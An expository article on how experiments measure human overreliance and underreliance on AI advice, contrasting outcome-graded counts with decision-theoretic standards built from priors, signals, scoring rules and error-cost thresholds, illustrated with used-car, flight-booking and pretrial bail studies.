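# Payoffs and the decision problem in experiments on reliance on AI

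## How experiments measure reliance on AI

People who take advice from an AI system usually make the final decision themselves. A physician can overrule a program that analyzes scans, and a loan officer can approve an applicant despite a model's prediction of default. Researchers, many of them in human-computer interaction, run experiments to study how people use this freedom. They show participants a series of cases, each with a recommendation from an AI system, and record who follows it and when. They call following the recommendation reliance. Reliance describes what people do, which may not match how much they trust the system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a client may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available.

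Many of these experiments conclude that participants relied on the AI too much (overreliance) or too little (underreliance). That conclusion compares what people did with what they should have done, so it presupposes a standard for a good decision. Researchers mostly judge decisions in hindsight, by whether the AI's recommendation was right. This standard is easy to apply, but it can classify people as overreliant or underreliant even when they decided as well as anyone could.

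### A study from the participant's side

An online experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, is typical in most respects. The participant sees a used-car listing with photographs, mileage, equipment and the seller's asking price. The AI's assessment, "Reasonable" or "Overpriced", appears beside the listing. The researchers had generated these assessments beforehand with the language model GPT-5.1. After at least 20 seconds, the participant picks one of the same two answers. After 16 cars and a questionnaire, the participant receives £2.50 for about 17 minutes of work, regardless of accuracy. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answer for each listing, and the researchers chose their pool of 64 listings so that the AI was right on exactly three quarters of them. The 240 participants saw four different versions of the display, some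 with explanations and some with separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications.

In many experiments, the participant first answers alone, then sees the AI's recommendation, then answers again and may change their mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments and found this sequence in 20 of them. The participants were novices, often crowd workers, in 20 of the 22 experiments, and the "AI" was simulated in seven.

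### Counting by outcome

The usual definitions judge reliance in hindsight, so a participant overrelies by accepting a wrong recommendation and underrelies by rejecting a correct one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the ideal behind these definitions, which is that to complement the system, people need to follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance slightly more broadly, to include delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. Applying that definition requires an account of when delegation is undesirable, which a count of right and wrong recommendations cannot provide.

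The car study could be reported as showing mainly underreliance or mainly overreliance, depending on how the errors are counted. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and accepted wrong advice in about 15.3%, so underreliance was more common by count. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so there was far more right advice to reject. Participants rejected about 28% of the right recommendations and accepted about 61% of the wrong ones, so overreliance had the higher rate. The ranking by count also depends on how often the AI errs, which the researchers had fixed. At the same two rates, overreliance would be more common by count if the AI erred on 40% of the listings instead of 25%.

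There is a further difficulty with studies that collect only one answer per case. If the participant and the AI agree, nobody can tell whether the participant followed the advice or would have said the same thing without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore build their measures on the two-answer design. With right and wrong as the only values, a first answer, a recommendation and a final answer can combine in eight ways. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out the labels that each approach attaches to them:

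| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Label by outcome alone | Label using the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate | left out |
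| right | right | wrong | underreliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | left out |

The seventh row explains why the first answer matters. This participant was wrong before the AI came in and stayed wrong, and the outcome count still books the trial as overreliance on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues drop all four cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. From the others they compute two proportions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that the participant corrects when the advice is right:

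$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that the participant keeps when the advice is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

Suppose someone starts out wrong on ten cases where the AI is right and switches to the AI's answer on six of them. Their RAIR is 0.6. If they start out right on five cases where the AI is wrong and keep their answer on four, their RSR is 0.8. Together, the two measures give more information than a single accuracy figure. In the 200-participant experiment that introduced them, explanations of the AI's advice helped people accept correct advice (RAIR) but did not significantly change how often they rejected incorrect advice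 (RSR).

Researchers have adopted these measures quickly. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten report RAIR and nine report RSR, while 13 report overreliance and eight report underreliance in the older sense. Final accuracy is the most common measure, reported in 16. Eight experiments report the agreement fraction, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) define in *Knowing About Knowing* as the share of all decisions that match the system's. Eight report the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. Neither fraction accounts for who was right. Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these cruder measures are probably more common in the field than in their sample.

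RAIR and RSR leave out trials on which the participant's first answer already matched the advice. They still depend on hindsight, because whether the advice turned out right determines which formula a trial enters. This matters a good deal in a case that Schemmer and colleagues describe, where an AI's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect. The best policy is then to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average, and never to follow it if it is worse. Someone who correctly chooses to always follow it gets a perfect RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0. Schemmer and colleagues set this case aside and concentrate on tasks where many of the errors have a recognisable pattern. The designer of an experiment would have to show that its task is of this kind.

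### The umbrella on a dry day

A forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, and an app recommends taking an umbrella. A commuter takes one, and the day stays dry. She decided well, because rain was more likely than not and getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. But the outcome count classifies her choice as overreliance, because the recommendation she accepted turned out to be wrong. It classifies her neighbour, who left his umbrella at home because he never listens to forecasts, as relying appropriately.

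Running more trials does not remove this kind of luck from the measure. If the forecast is accurate, about 30 of every 100 such days will be dry, and the commuter who sensibly takes her umbrella every time will be counted as overrelying on the forecast on those 30 days. She cannot tell from the forecast which days they will be.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, made this objection to research on AI advice and named the two standards. Under the usual standard, outcome-graded reliance, a person should accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. Fok and Weld ask whether consulting the best doctor in the world was inappropriate if the treatment then went badly. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Outcome grading requires the loan officer to follow the advice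 in one case and reject it in the other, on the same evidence.

Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately by accepting the recommendation when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, and rejecting it otherwise. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, the choice is appropriate even in the one case in 100,000 when the AI is wrong.

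This seems clearly the better standard, but it is harder to apply. The main difficulty, which Fok and Weld raise themselves, is deciding what information the expectation should be based on. A participant might know only the AI's past record. They might also see features of the case that make an error likely, much as an experienced photographer expects a camera's automatic exposure to fail on snow. Or they might know that this AI rarely gives false alarms, and so accept its positive findings but check the negative ones. Accepting the same advice can be right given one of these kinds of information and wrong given another. Fok and Weld also say that the best strategy is to rely on whoever is most likely to be correct, but that holds only if all mistakes are equally bad. A commuter carrying a paper manuscript has reason to take an umbrella at a 30% chance of rain, even though a dry day is more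 likely.

### Two verdicts on the same team

Counts made in hindsight can also contradict a simpler comparison of scores. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) consider people who do better with an AI's advice than without it, but worse than the AI alone. These people appear to underrely on the AI, since they would have scored higher by following every recommendation. But Guo and colleagues observe that researchers who sort the errors by outcome find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance by the usual definition.

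Most of a participant's errors can count as overreliance even when always following the AI would have improved their score. In a hypothetical experiment, an AI is right on 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A participant rejects 15 of its recommendations, ten of them right and five wrong, and accepts the rest. The participant gets 70 cases right, five fewer than they would have by always following the AI. Of the 30 errors, ten come from rejecting right advice and 20 from accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance.

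The two verdicts compare the participant with different baselines. In a task with two answers, only rejections can make the participant's score differ from the AI's. Each rejection of right advice loses a point, and each rejection of wrong advice gains one. Accepting wrong advice doesn't affect this comparison because the AI alone makes the same mistakes. The outcome count includes those acceptances because its baseline is someone who is never wrong. In the car study, participants lost 20.8 percentage points by rejecting right advice and gained 9.7 by rejecting wrong advice, which put them about 11 points below the AI's 75%.

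A designer who reads the hypothetical result as overreliance may add warnings that make people more sceptical of every recommendation. If the participant then rejects twice as many recommendations in the same proportion, 20 correct and ten incorrect, the score falls from 70 to 65. The participant lacks a way to tell which recommendations to reject. Guo and colleagues trace the contradiction to a definition that combines two tasks, judging how reliable the AI is overall and judging whether to follow it in a particular case. They separate the losses from each task by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker.

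They also object that the usual definition only sorts trials into categories and counts them, so a small mistake counts as much as a serious one. Accepting wrong advice is a small mistake, if it is one at all, when the AI and the person were about equally likely to be right, but a serious one when the person was much more likely to be right.

### What the counts are good for

Outcome counts are still useful. They record how often people accept wrong advice, which anyone responsible for a system would want to know, whether or not those people could have avoided the error. They also let researchers compare the behaviour of randomly assigned groups without a theory of what participants ought to have done. In the car study, participants who saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications accepted right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often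 (35.8% against 41.9%). Mishra and colleagues conclude that the extra detail made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

On some tasks, judging a participant's reliance in hindsight also gives nearly the same result as judging whether their strategy was good. When an AI claims that a maze has an exit and draws the path, a participant can trace the line and see whether it runs through a wall. Accepting a bad path is then a mistake the participant could have avoided, provided checking was worth the effort. Participants can't check predictions of car prices, loan defaults or reoffending in this way.

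To claim that people relied too much on AI in tasks like those, a researcher must specify four parts of the decision problem, which is decision theorists' term for the full description of a choice under uncertainty. The scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of an answer and a true state of affairs, which defines what it means to do well. The error penalties are the differences in score between the right and the wrong answer, and they determine whether a false alarm is as bad as a miss. The prior is the probability of each state before the participant sees anything about the current case, such as the share of listings in the experiment that are overpriced. The information is everything the researchers tell and show the participant, from the AI's track record to its recommendation on the current case. It matters because participants can't act on a probability they had no way to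 estimate.

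## The parts of a decision problem

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) combines these parts into one definition intended for any experiment that judges how well people decide. The definition draws on statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, and on information economics, which studies the value of information to someone making a choice. In the paper's running example, a person sees a flight's details and an AI system's prediction of whether it will be delayed, then decides whether to book it.

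### Booking a flight

The *state*, written θ, is a fact that is unknown to the participant when they choose and is later used to score their choice. Here it has two possible values, delay and no delay. In general, there are finitely many possible states, and exactly one of them holds.

The *action*, written *a*, is the participant's response, here to book or not to book. In a diagnosis task, the actions and the states are the same list of diseases, because the doctor names one and the patient has one. In the flight task, the actions don't match the states in this way, since someone can sensibly refuse a flight that will probably leave on time. The response can also be a number, such as the probability of a delay. In a blog post that preceded the paper, Jessica Hullman stressed that a decision need not feel like a real-world choice between a few options, as long as researchers can evaluate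 the response once they know the state.

The *signal*, written *v*, is everything on the screen that bears on the state: the origin and destination, the departure time, the carrier, and its delays over the past 30 days, as well as the AI's prediction.

The *data-generating model*, written π(*v*, θ), gives the probability of each combination of signal and state that a trial can present. It describes the experiment, and air travel at large may look quite different. If researchers fill half of their trials with delayed flights, the chance of a delay in the experiment is one half, whatever the airlines' record. Adding up the probabilities over all signals gives the *prior* probability of each state:

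$$p(\theta) = \sum_{v} \pi(v, \theta)$$

The last part is the *scoring rule*, written *S*(*a*, θ). Hullman and colleagues use these scores, which could be in dollars:

| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Do not book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Booking a flight that turns out to be delayed is the worse of the two possible mistakes. It scores 1.8 less than not booking it, while passing up a flight that leaves on time scores 1.0 less than booking it.

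### From the signal to the best action

Working out the best action takes two steps. A rational participant first combines the prior with the signal to get the *posterior*, the probability of each state given what is on the screen. Bayes' rule does this by taking the probability of the signal and the state together and dividing it by the total probability of the signal:

$$q(\theta) = \pi(\theta \mid v) = \frac{\pi(v, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(v, \theta')}$$

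Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the AI's prediction is the only signal, and each trial presents one of 100 flights, chosen at random:

| | Delay | No delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI predicts a delay | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| AI predicts no delay | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The prior probability of a delay is 20%. When the AI predicts a delay, the posterior is 12 out of 30, or 40%. When it predicts no delay, the posterior is 8 out of 70, or about 11%.

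The participant then weights each score by the posterior and picks the action with the highest expected score. Hullman and colleagues call this the *normative decision*:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\, S(a, \theta)$$

At a 40% chance of delay, the two sums are:

- Book: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.10
- Do not book: 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.02

When the AI predicts a delay, not booking is best, by 0.12. At the prior of 20%, booking would have been best, with an expected payoff of 0.20 against −0.24 for not booking, so the AI's prediction changes what the participant should do. The best choice switches when the probability of a delay reaches about 36%, a threshold that depends only on the error costs. The AI is wrong on 18 of the 30 flights for which it predicts a delay, so counting overreliance by outcome would record 18 cases for a participant who rightly books none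 of the 30.

Researchers can rarely tell participants the whole data-generating model, because with many flight details there are too many combinations to list. They might instead show a sample of past flights, with each flight's details, the AI's prediction and the outcome. Hullman and colleagues then compute the posterior from that sample, because a rational participant would have nothing else to go on. This can change which action is best. If only three in ten of the sampled flights with a predicted delay were delayed, a participant who takes the sample at face value should book (0.05 against −0.11), although booking is a mistake under the full model. The normative decision is the best action given the information supplied, so a participant can make it and still do worse than someone who knew more.

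### When a study may call people biased

Hullman and colleagues conclude from this definition that a study may attribute poor results to bias only if a rational agent who started with what participants were given, and perceived it perfectly, could have worked out the best action. They found that most of the studies they audited fail this test.

The argument starts from the idea that a decision is flawed when the participant had a better option. Booking at a 40% chance of delay is flawed in this sense because it gives up 0.12 on average. A low score alone doesn't show that a decision was flawed, since it may come from bad luck or from a task that nobody could do well.

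Which action is better depends on both the probabilities and the scoring rule. Suppose the chance of delay is still 40%, but the participant earns one point for booking a punctual flight or avoiding a delayed one, and nothing otherwise. Booking then has an expected score of 0.6 and not booking 0.4, so the best action changes from not booking to booking, even though the participant knows nothing new about the flight.

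Researchers always choose a scoring rule when they analyze their data, but participants can try to score well under it only if they know what it is. If the instructions omit the rule, or the information participants need to form a posterior, even a perfect reasoner has to guess. A participant whose guess differs from what the researchers assumed will score badly without having made an error of judgment.

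The guesses will also vary from person to person, so their answers can't be compared. Suppose two participants both conclude that the chance of delay is 40%, and nobody has told them how their answers will be scored. One imagines flying to a wedding and decides not to book. The other treats the task as a quiz about whether the flight will be on time, and books the flight. Each has chosen the best action for the problem they thought they were solving. In the data, one person heeded the AI's warning and the other overrode it, and researchers may look for the cause in trust or the screen layout. Jessica Hullman, in a blog post about the paper, calls this "heterogeneity by design". The experimenters created the variation by leaving the problem open, and they can't separate it from real differences in how well people decide.

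Hullman and colleagues argue that participants should be told how often flights run late, even if they already know something about flights. Otherwise the study also grades how closely their prior beliefs match the researcher's choice of trials, and only participants who happen to share the researcher's beliefs can do well. Hullman and colleagues also raise fairness as a concern, comparing the problem to crowdsourcing, where workers can read a task in several plausible ways but get paid for only one. Researchers can still make use of what participants know by collecting each person's own prediction before showing the AI's, treating it as part of the signal, and defining the decision as a choice between the two predictions.

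Instructions can meet the criterion without specifying everything, because a gap does no harm if every sensible way of filling it leads to the same action. For example, both scoring rules above favour staying away at a 95% chance of delay. The prior is also unnecessary if the display states the posterior. Gaps matter when the actions have similar expected payoffs, and researchers often choose such cases to test whether an explanation or a warning makes a difference.

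Meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee a useful study. Participants may skip or misread the instructions, so any test for bias also tests whether they understood the task. A fully specified problem can also fail to address the research question. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment on election forecasts in which each participant supports an assigned party, sees a forecast and chooses whether to vote. Participants earn $0.25 whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free, and votes don't affect the result, though the instructions don't make this clear. No choice is better than any other, so the researchers have no basis for saying that one forecast chart led to better voting decisions. If they charged $0.25 to vote and explained how the simulation works, the best choice would clearly be never to vote. But the experiment would then measure how many people were confused.

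### What a study can show without a full decision problem

An underspecified study can still support causal claims. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI's recommendations, give them no prior and no scoring rule, and find higher average accuracy in the group with the AI. Hullman and colleagues accept that the AI caused the difference, but they reject the claim that people without the AI decided badly, because participants were graded using information they never had.

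The used-car finding about more detailed assessments is a causal claim of this sort. It can therefore support the conclusion that people agreed with the AI more, even if it can't show that they relied on the AI too much. This may not help readers decide which display to build, since more agreement could be good or bad for them. A difference in accuracy is more useful if accuracy is what they care about and their cases resemble the ones in the experiment.

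Researchers can also describe how people approach a decision, without grading them. Hullman's example is a study of how child welfare workers screen cases. The researchers may be trying to discover the workers' scoring rule, so it is reasonable not to specify one in advance. Once researchers have learned what people in a setting value, they can write it down as a scoring rule and give it to new participants in an experiment that does evaluate decisions.

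### Objections to a rational standard

Hullman and colleagues use the rational agent as a point of reference, not as a prediction about behaviour. This is their reply to the objection that people don't reason by Bayes' rule, so comparing them with an agent who does sets them up to fail. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) take the same position in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, on which the definition builds. They compare their method to research on perception that measures human eyesight against an ideal observer, who extracts all the information in an image. Nobody expects people to match the ideal observer, but how far they fall short is informative. Wu, Guo and colleagues concede that if human behaviour bears no relation to the ideal, design changes meant to bring people closer to it may not work. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly defines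 the value of a signal by its optimal use and separately models how people misread, overweight or underweight it.

A harder version of the objection concerns effort, since thinking takes time and energy that the researchers' scoring rule usually leaves out. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. A rational person accepts when

$$P_{\text{AI}} > P_{\text{H}} - \frac{\lambda}{\nu + \beta}$$

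where the *P*s are the chances that the AI and the human are right, λ is the cost of the effort, and ν + β is the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. If an answer takes 2 cents' worth of effort and being right is worth 10 cents more than being wrong, it makes sense to follow an AI that is up to 20 percentage points less accurate than oneself. A researcher who scores only accuracy would call this overreliance. The person has in fact solved their own problem correctly, and the researcher has graded a different one. This doesn't defeat the use of a rational standard, because the scoring rule can include a charge for time or effort. But effort is hard to put a price on, and a study that ignores it will tend to blame people for saving it.

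Another objection is that maximizing expected utility is a contested ideal. Its defenders derive it from a few conditions on consistent preference, set out by the statistician Leonard Savage among others, and critics dispute some of those conditions. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge the dispute but argue that a researcher who prefers another standard should defend it with equal rigour, deriving it from assumptions that others can inspect. They think few alternatives have been defended this way.

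That reply doesn't establish that expected utility is the right standard, but the criterion depends on expected utility less than the objection implies. Suppose a cautious traveller always chooses the action with the least bad worst case. Under the flight payoffs, the worst outcome is −1 for booking and −0.5 for not booking, so this traveller never books, whatever the chance of delay. Researchers who adopted this rule wouldn't need to tell participants the prior, but they would still need to tell them the payoffs. A different standard therefore changes which information is sufficient, but doesn't justify grading people on information they lacked.

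The last objection is that imposing one scoring rule on everyone in an experiment hides the variety in what people value, such as their different reasons for booking a flight. Hullman and colleagues connect this objection to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, the harm that can follow when a clear, ready-made target crowds out the range of things people care about. Some researchers leave the goal open for a related reason. They believe participants will then behave more as they do in everyday life.

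Hullman and colleagues respond that leaving the goal undefined doesn't give participants the goals they would have in real life. A traveller studies a flight's record closely because she has to arrive in time for an important event, and a citizen may vote in order to feel like a good citizen. A participant clicking through 20 hypothetical flights has neither motive, so she guesses what the experimenter wants. Participants' goals therefore vary, but nobody knows whether they vary in the same way as goals outside the laboratory. Hullman suspects that some of the resistance to her approach comes from distrust of anything labelled "rational" and from a feeling that an undefined goal makes research more valid.

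The reply answers the claim that vagueness is realistic, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about variety, because an experiment with one fixed rule shows only how people decide under that rule. A display that helps people who dread delays may be useless to people who mind missing a cheap fare. Researchers can address this by running the experiment under several scoring rules and stating each one to the participants. This costs more, but every answer can still be interpreted.

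### Where the definition applies

An experiment contains a decision problem if it meets two conditions, whether or not its designers think in these terms. First, there must be some uncertainty about the state, which excludes a study with a single trial that looks the same to everyone. Second, researchers must be able to score the quality of a decision consistently across participants, which excludes studies of emotional responses and of whether someone likes recommended music.

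Commenters on Hullman's first post questioned the need for uncertainty, since people also face hard decisions when they know exactly what each option will bring. She agreed that they had a point about decisions in general, but for experiments she proposed treating the state as uncertain whenever it varies between trials, even if the signal determines it completely. By this definition, the state is uncertain when people judge whether a product review is positive, although the text contains the answer, and when they check an AI's path through a maze. A rational agent who has looked at the maze assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to the path being valid, so the best answer is always the correct one.

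Conversations with language models are much harder to describe as decision problems. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user and a model go back and forth, with no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice. The model may give arguments for two options without choosing one, or a good argument for a bad recommendation. If a user is persuaded by the argument but doesn't follow the recommendation, it is unclear whether they relied on the model. The definition of success also varies by task, and advice about a relationship or a career may have no correct answer to compare it with.

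These difficulties affect different parts of the definition. A signal can be any amount of text, so a long conversation is no obstacle in itself. Researchers can let people talk to a model freely and then ask for one final choice with a stated score. Supplying the probabilities is harder, because participants can't know how often a conversation like theirs accompanies a right answer unless the researchers give them some track record to judge by. The set of possible actions can also be unlimited. A programmer who writes code with a model's help could submit any of endlessly many programs, and a set of tests can score each one. The researchers can tell which of two programs did better, but they can't search all possible programs for the one with the highest expected score, so they have a scoring rule without a computable best action.

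Researchers can construct the missing list for some kinds of text. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) scores the comments that students write about each other's homework. A language model first summarizes the instructor's reviews of several submissions for the same assignment into separate points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then records whether each instructor review agrees with each point, disagrees, or doesn't address it. These records serve as the states, and their frequencies across submissions as the prior. The model sorts a student's comment in the same way, and an ordinary numerical scoring rule compares the student's record with the instructor's. On data from real courses, the scores ranked the students' comments much as the instructor did.

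Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, explain that the method is guaranteed to reward honest answers if the language model correctly identifies what each text says about each point. Asking a model to grade the text directly offers no such guarantee, so students might score higher by inventing comments. The method also needs reference answers to a group of similar tasks, which an instructor can supply for homework but nobody has for a decision such as whether to leave a job.

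For open-ended uses like that one, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by what happens to the user. Someone overrelies if they rely on the model and don't get the result they wanted, and underrelies if they go without the model and fail at something they could only have achieved by relying on it. The advantage is that the scoring rule comes from the user's own goals. But, as with the umbrella on a dry day, a good decision can be scored as a mistake because of how things turned out. A person who takes sound career advice and then loses the new job because the company fails would count as having overrelied. The definition of overreliance also doesn't require that they would have done better without the advice, although the definition of underreliance includes that comparison.

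## How error costs decide when following the AI is right

In the flight example, the best choice changed from booking to not booking once the chance of a delay passed about 36%. Changing the scores moves this decision threshold, which changes the cases in which a person should follow the AI.

### Deriving the threshold

Under the flight payoffs, the right action scores 1.8 more than the wrong one if the flight is late, and 1.0 more if it is on time. Call these gains $G_{\text{late}}$ and $G_{\text{on time}}$, and let *q* be the probability of a delay. A traveller who refuses the flight gains $G_{\text{late}}$ with probability *q* and gives up $G_{\text{on time}}$ with probability 1 − *q*. Refusing is better when

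$$q \, G_{\text{late}} > (1-q)\, G_{\text{on time}}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{G_{\text{on time}}}{G_{\text{on time}} + G_{\text{late}}}$$

With the flight payoffs, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1.8), or about 0.36. If the two mistakes cost the same, it is 0.5.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two gains. Doubling every score doesn't change it, and neither does paying a bonus for every late flight regardless of the traveller's choice. If one mistake is *r* times as bad as the other, the threshold for guarding against the worse mistake is 1/(1 + *r*). Suppose missing a case of some disease is three times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 25%, so a doctor should order further tests for a patient with a 30% chance of having the disease, even if an AI has classed the patient as healthy and is probably right.

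*On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) applies the same reasoning to jurors, who can convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty or innocent. A juror who assigns a value to each of the four outcomes and maximizes expected utility will convict only above some probability of guilt. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A juror who is 80% sure of guilt should then acquit.

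### One choice, two verdicts

Suppose the AI predicts that a flight will leave on time, but the carrier has had a bad month. Everything on the screen, including the prediction, puts the chance of a delay at 40%. Whether the traveller should act on the prediction depends on the error costs:

| | Equal costs (threshold 50%) | Flight payoffs (threshold 36%) |
|---|---|---|
| Books, as the prediction suggests | correct | overreliance |
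| Refuses | underreliance | correct |

The traveller thinks the AI is probably right, but under the flight payoffs she should still reject its advice, because a 40% chance of losing 1.8 is a larger expected loss (0.72) than a 60% chance of losing 1.0 (0.60).

The example also shows why a prediction is different from advice. An AI that names the more likely state will predict "no delay" whenever the chance of a delay is below 50%. Under the flight payoffs, the traveller should override that prediction when the chance is between 36% and 50%. She should never override a prediction of delay, because any chance above 50% is also above 36%. She will therefore accept every prediction of delay and reject some predictions of no delay. A researcher might mistake this for a bias towards bad news, although she is applying the payoffs correctly.

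Accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, gives both kinds of mistake the same weight. Researchers who grade by accuracy have therefore set the error costs equal, even if they never considered costs. Equal costs are a legitimate choice if participants know about them. Hullman and colleagues describe a hypothetical flight experiment in which participants are told that they start with $10 and lose $0.50 for each mistake of either kind. Booking then means that a participant puts the chance of a delay below 50%. Under the unequal flight payoffs, booking means that they put it below 36%. Researchers who grade by a different rule from the one participants followed will therefore misread their choices.

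Error costs can determine whether people should use an AI's predictions. In the earlier example of 100 flights, where the prediction was the only signal, the chance of a delay was 40% after a warning and about 11% after a prediction of no delay. Following both kinds of prediction is the best policy only if booking a late flight is between 1.5 and 7.75 times as bad as passing up a punctual one. Below that range, the traveller should book every flight, and above it she should book none. The flight payoffs have a ratio of 1.8, so she should follow the predictions. If the two errors had equal costs, she should ignore the AI and book every flight, which is the right choice on 80 of the 100 flights, compared with 74 if she follows every prediction. Heeding this AI's warnings is therefore overreliance when choices are graded by accuracy, but ignoring them is underreliance under the flight payoffs.

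### How much a mistake costs

The loss from choosing the wrong action grows with the distance between the probability and the threshold *t*:

$$\text{expected loss} = (G_{\text{on time}} + G_{\text{late}}) \times |q - t|$$

Under the flight payoffs, this gives the 0.12 loss from booking at a 40% chance of delay. The loss is less than 0.04 at 37% and 1.52 at 90%. A participant would have to make this mistake about 13 times at 40% to lose as much as by making it once at 90%.

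An experiment made up mostly of close cases can therefore find a lot of overreliance that barely lowers participants' scores. Reporting the average loss in score alongside the counts shows readers how much the mistakes mattered.

The size of the loss also affects whether advice is worth giving. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) note that advice can improve an expert's decision only if it contradicts the expert's first judgment, and that resolving a contradiction takes time. In a close case, the time may be worth more than the improvement. They therefore design AI advisors to account for both the loss that each final decision causes in its setting and the value of the expert's attention. The advisors give no advice when the expected benefit doesn't justify the attention it would take. In tests using real data and simulated advice-taking, these advisors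 added more value than the alternatives, while advisors trained only to be accurate on their own could leave experts worse off than with no advice. These results depend on how well the simulation captures the way experts respond to advice. Regardless of the simulation, a less accurate advisor can be more useful if it is right where the expert's mistakes cause large losses.

### Judges and a pretrial risk score

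The most detailed evidence on error costs comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a person's first hearing after an arrest, a judge either requires cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which involves no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history, rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Another formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,891 first-arrest cases from a trial that randomized whether the judge saw the assessment.

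The judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation in about 30% of cases without the assessment and about 25% with it. In roughly seven out of ten disagreements, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge accepted a signature bond. Whether the judge relied on the formula too little depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a new offence.

Ben-Michael and colleagues leave that comparison open. They call it a false positive when the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a false negative when someone on a signature bond goes on to offend or miss court. A false negative costs 1, and a false positive costs an amount ℓ that they vary from 0.01 to 100. The average cost of a way of deciding is then

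$$\text{share of false negatives} + \ell \times \text{share of false positives}$$

When ℓ = 1, this is the ordinary misclassification rate. Cash bail is right when the chance of misconduct exceeds ℓ/(1 + ℓ), by the same derivation as for flights.

Researchers can't count the false positives directly, because when a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. This is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that it arises because the evaluation data come from the same decision process that researchers hope to improve.

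Randomization solves part of the problem because, on average, it gives the cases with and without the assessment the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge accepts signature bonds from more of these people in one group, correspondingly fewer of them face unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore estimate how the assessment changed the judge's errors without knowing how many errors the judge made in either group, and they found no significant change.

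Comparing the judge with the formula acting alone is harder, because no group of cases went through the formula alone. Where the judge required bail and the formula recommended a signature bond, the outcome on a signature bond is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the most and least favourable possibilities for the formula and prefer one side only if the data support it across that whole range. The published article gives the resulting cost ratio for new crimes, and in a 2024 preprint Ben-Michael and colleagues also report the ratios for missed court dates and violent crimes. The last column translates each ratio into a decision threshold:

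| Outcome | Share of cases | Judge preferred if a false positive costs at least | Equivalent threshold for cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 18% | 1.63 | 62% |
| New crime | 25% | 1.78 | 64% |
| New violent crime | 5% | 0.35 | 26% |

Below these ratios, the data don't settle which is better. The formula alone was never clearly better at any ratio tested.

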